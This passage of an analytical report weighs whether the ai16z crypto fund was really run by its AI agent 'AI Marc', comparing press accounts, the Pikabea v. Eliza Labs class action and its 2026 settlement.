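| Posting | An agent that runs its own account on X | Posts, replies and searches without human input, apart from fixes | How often people stepped in; the date of the last post |
| Gathering tips | A private chat where the agent scores token holders' advice | Closed testing in December 2024; a later mention of paper-trading tests | How many tips came in; whether any led to a real trade |
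| Choosing trades | AI Marc as "shot caller" | Fixed selling rules; 70% of profits into ai16z; a sale that Walters proposed and cancelled | Whether a language model ever chose an investment |
| Placing trades | Autonomous orders with real money | A swap on a test wallet by 8 November 2024; a reported purchase of over 200,000 ai16z tokens | When live trading began and ended; how many orders people placed by hand |
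| Custody | Keys generated inside a TEE, out of developers' reach | Test servers at launch; a multisig wallet for creator funds; TEE and split keys still on to-do lists in March 2025 | Who could use the fund's keys |

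## How journalists, token buyers and the founder judged the claims

Within a week of the launch, the crypto news site Protos wrote that no AI was managing ai16z's money. It said that people ran every fund on Daos.fun and traded memecoins with buyers' money, and that a person held the private keys. Protos called the marketing "AI-washing", after greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally responsible it is.

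### How well the Protos article holds up

Protos based its argument mainly on how Daos.fun worked. Under the site's rules, a fund's creator controlled its wallet, and ai16z's creator was a human, Walters. Protos added that Daos.fun was careful never to claim that AI agents owned or controlled any funds. This part of the argument was sound, and it agrees with the project's own notes from the same week, when AI Marc was still on a test server and the team was still working on the code for token swaps.

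But this doesn't mean that people made every decision. Walters could have held the keys while AI Marc picked the investments, just as the owner of a brokerage account can let a program choose all the trades and still be able to withdraw the money. Protos cited no wallet records and gave no example of a trade that a person had made for ai16z. It had good grounds for saying that AI Marc was not beyond human control, but that is a weaker claim than "human-operated" in its headline.

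The article also came too early to settle what happened later. Claim Depot dates it to 30 October 2024, but Protos compared the token's value with its peak "yesterday", which suggests the 28th. Both dates are before AI Marc's first swap on a test wallet and about six weeks before Walters said the agent was trading.

Protos confused the token's market capitalization with the fund's assets. It also overstated Andreessen's support by describing the fund as "endorsed" by him, when his posts about it were closer to jokes.

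Protos left out the FAQ, which described autonomous trading as a future step. The FAQ only partly defends the project, because the fund's page on Daos.fun said "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen", and buyers who didn't find the FAQ would have missed the caveat. Another fund on the site, Sequoai Capital, put its caveat in its description, which said it "may or may not use AI to help make calculated bets".

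Some people took the description literally, judging by comments that Protos collected. "First AI agent running a fund by itself," one user wrote. Another wrote, "An AI agent that will trade on its own," which was closer to the FAQ's wording. Protos reported that claims about the first memecoin fund run entirely by an AI got tens of thousands of views.

Protos also raised a legal problem with the claim that an AI managed the fund, and called the claim "a gamble of wordplay". People who manage other people's money in the United States have duties such as keeping records, making disclosures and, often, registering with regulators. If a person holds the keys, saying that an AI manages the fund may not remove those duties.

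### What the favourable accounts relied on

The newsletter Outpost's *Big Brain Breakdown* took almost the opposite view. It called ai16z "the first true agentic protocol" and said that "AI Marc Andreessen is allocating capital". Outpost used "agentic protocol" to mean an AI system that makes money without human employees, by selling products or speculating.

Outpost's main reason was the marketplace of trust. It expected the system to improve itself, because members who gave good advice would gain influence. That described the plan fairly, but the plan was not evidence that AI Marc was allocating anything, and Outpost's key takeaways do not mention a trade. ai16z also didn't fit Outpost's own definition, because people wrote the software, ran the servers and decided what to do with tokens from partner projects.

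More neutral reporting sometimes presented plans as working features too. In January 2025, Unchained reported in *ai16z is rebranding as elizaos after request from venture firm a16z* that token holders "collaborate" with AI Marc to propose and vote on investments. But the formal voting system had not launched yet. The same article quotes Walters as saying that holders would vote on future changes "when our DAO voting module launches".

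Protos based its argument on who controlled the wallet, while Outpost based its argument on what the software was supposed to become. Neither argument could show who or what was choosing the trades, and there may have been few trades to examine in October 2024.

### The dispute over the name

Andreessen Horowitz objected to the project's name, not to its claims about AI. In January 2025 Chris Dixon, managing partner of the firm's crypto arm, told the Unchained podcast, "We were not connected with AI16z." He said the firm had asked the project to change its name because it "was creating a little bit of confusion". A spokesperson confirmed to Unchained that "we" meant Andreessen Horowitz rather than the crypto arm.

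Walters announced the new name, ElizaOS, on the project's Discord server. He presented the change as part of the project's expansion, and his spokesperson would not say whether the firm had asked for it. *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026) dates the announcement to 26 January, but Claim Depot places it shortly after Dixon's interview, which it dates to 28 January. The earlier date fits Unchained's report that Walters made the announcement on a Sunday.

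Dixon was otherwise friendly about the project, saying, "I love to see the experimentation with all the AI agent bots." He did not say whether he thought AI Marc was really investing. His statement is mainly relevant to affiliation, because it suggests that some people had mistaken a parody for one of the firm's projects.

Unchained reported the token's price as 58 cents, down 53% in 30 days. Nearly all of those 30 days came before the name change was announced, so the change can't explain most of the fall.

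### Walters's view a year after the launch

In an October 2025 interview, Walters said people probably should not give an AI agent money and expect a profit. The fund's one-year term was due to end that month.

This is technically consistent with his December 2024 description of AI Marc as "an autonomous investment agent" with about $8 million under management, since an agent can trade on its own and lose money. But it falls well short of his launch goal of beating Andreessen at investing.

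It also shows how much the token's price had depended on hope. In December 2024 the token's market value was about 38 times the fund's assets. The fund would have had to grow about 38-fold in its remaining ten months for someone who bought at that price to get their money back from the assets alone. Buyers could also profit without that growth if other people were enthusiastic enough to pay a higher price for the token.

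Walters may have drawn on AI Marc's results or only on a general view of the technology. It is hard to tell which, because the project never published a record of gains and losses.

### Pikabea v. Eliza Labs

In April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, filed a proposed class action in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, if the court allows it. The defendants in Pikabea v. Eliza Labs (No. 1:26-cv-03238) were Eliza Labs, Walters, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the ai16z DAO and 50 unnamed people. Burwick Law represented Pikabea.

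Sources give four different dates for the lawsuit's filing. Castro gives 16 April, citing the law firm's own case filing, and Claim Depot gives 20 April. Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* gives 21 April, and Le's *ElizaOS Token Collapses After Treasury-Draining Lawsuit Settlement* (2026) gives 22 April. The 22nd is too late, because the suit already appears in the project's log for 21 April. The 20th seems most likely, because Claim Depot reports that the proposed class covered people who bought the token up to that day, and Blockport reports that the class period ended on the day of filing.

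According to Claim Depot, Pikabea made six legal claims:

- deceptive business practices, under New York law
- false advertising, under New York law
- unfair competition, under California law
- false advertising, under California law
- negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly making a false statement that someone relies on
- unjust enrichment, which means keeping money that in fairness belongs to someone else

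None of the six claims is for fraud in the usual legal sense, which would require proof that the defendants knew their statements were false, although Claim Depot and Blockport put the word "fraud" in their headlines. The main test under New York's law on deceptive practices is whether the conduct would mislead a reasonable consumer. The court might therefore have had to decide whether a reasonable buyer would believe "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen" or would look further and find the FAQ.

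Pikabea asked for damages, including triple damages, and the return of the defendants' profits. According to Castro, the law firm also wanted the court to treat the foundation's treasury as money owed to investors.

### The evidence behind the allegations

The complaint's most relevant allegation is that Walters and other insiders controlled a fund they had sold as autonomous and AI-managed. According to Blockport's summary, Pikabea alleged that people operated the investment system manually and that the core technology "did not exist as represented".

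| Allegation | Evidence mentioned |
|---|---|
| People operated a fund sold as autonomous | A news article from October 2024 |
| The project borrowed Andreessen Horowitz's reputation | The names, the token's rise after Andreessen's post, and Dixon's statement |
| Insiders sold at favourable moments | Wallet records |
| The move to a new token diluted existing holders | The way the project divided up the new supply |

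The news article, by Protos, is weak support for such a broad allegation. Claim Depot describes it as a report that people operated the AI agent, but Protos wrote about who managed the money and did not claim that a person wrote AI Marc's posts. The article also dates from the project's first week, so it can't show who made the trades over the following 18 months, roughly the period the lawsuit covered. The complaint may contain more evidence than its summaries do. If the case had continued, Pikabea's lawyers could have asked for server logs and the names of the people with access to the keys.

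The allegations about money did not depend on whether the agent was autonomous. One was that a wallet linked to a partner known as "Logan" had sold tokens just before an announcement by Walters. Another concerned the replacement of the ai16z token with ELIZAOS in October and November 2025, which raised the supply from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion. Pikabea alleged that existing holders received only 60% of the new supply, so someone with 1% of the old tokens would have ended up with 0.6% of the new ones. Walters had said in January 2025 that the name change would not involve any new tokens.

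### How the project and its token holders responded

Odilitime, the core developer, called the lawsuit without merit. According to ElizaOS (2026), he said the team had code to prove it had built everything it had committed to. This reasonably answers the charge that the technology was fake, since Eliza was real software that other developers used. It is a weaker answer to the charge that people ran the fund, because code can't show who was operating it. The claim that the team had built everything was also overstated, because six months earlier Walters had described the marketplace of trust as still under construction.

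The project said little else in public. Odilitime said that lawyers had advised silence, and by 23 April the project's X account had been inactive for nearly a month, according to elizaOS. The account went quiet before every reported filing date of the lawsuit, so the team may have known that a legal dispute was coming.

Token holders' complaints in the project's logs from that month were mostly about money. On 12 April, members objected that progress on the software was not helping the token's value. On 22 April, some alleged that insiders had dumped tokens and misappropriated others during the move to ELIZAOS (ElizaOS, 2026). Odilitime defended Walters personally and pointed to newer agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, as evidence of demand for software like Eliza. The complaints and the defence had little to do with whether AI Marc had ever managed the fund.

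### The settlement

On 4 August 2026, Walters announced on X that the project had settled. He said everything the foundation had left, including its treasury, went to some token holders represented by Burwick Law. He called their claim "ridiculous" in a passage quoted by The Block, but said the project did not have the capital to fight it.

The shortage of money was probably real. On 12 April, before any of the reported filing dates, Walters announced that Eliza Labs was shutting down. He cited a worsening market, missed revenue targets and a treasury heading toward zero, according to ElizaOS (2026). Le wrote that the settlement had reduced the treasury to zero, but much of the money may already have been gone.

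Castro found no terms in public filings as of 5 August, and Burwick Law had issued no statement. The terms do not seem to have appeared in any later filing. It is therefore not known how large the payment was or whether anyone outside the group of holders received any of it.

A settlement doesn't require a judge or jury to decide what happened, so neither Pikabea nor Walters had to prove whether people operated AI Marc's fund by hand. A defendant might settle because he expects to lose, or because he expects to win but can't pay the lawyers. The size of a settlement can sometimes indicate how strong the parties thought the case was. Here the project apparently paid whatever it had left, so even the exact figure would be little evidence of the merits.

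The court papers that end such a case may not reveal much either. Truth in Advertising's *Dudley v Hawaiis Best stip of dismissal* (2026), from an unrelated consumer case, is a joint notice that ended the lawsuit as soon as the two sides filed it. The plaintiff gave up the right to sue again over the same claims, but the other members of the proposed class did not. If Pikabea's case ended the same way, other buyers of ai16z could still sue, though there might be little money left to recover.

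Walters also defended his own conduct, writing that if he was a scammer, he was "the dumbest and worst scammer ever", because he had once had $25 million in his wallet and never dumped it on other holders. If true, this is some evidence that he did not set out to enrich himself. But as Castro pointed out, the insider-selling allegations centred on other people's wallets. Whether Walters sold also has no bearing on whether he exaggerated what the product could do autonomously.

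The token had lost nearly all its value by then. Its market capitalization peaked at about $2.6 billion in January 2025. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the figure in August 2026 at about $305,000, while Le gave $2.15 million. The figures probably differ because The Defiant counted the old ai16z tokens that people had never exchanged and Le counted the new ELIZAOS ones. Walters told holders to expect no buybacks or other support, and said he no longer owned any tokens. He kept the rights to Eliza and was already raising money to continue the software without a token.
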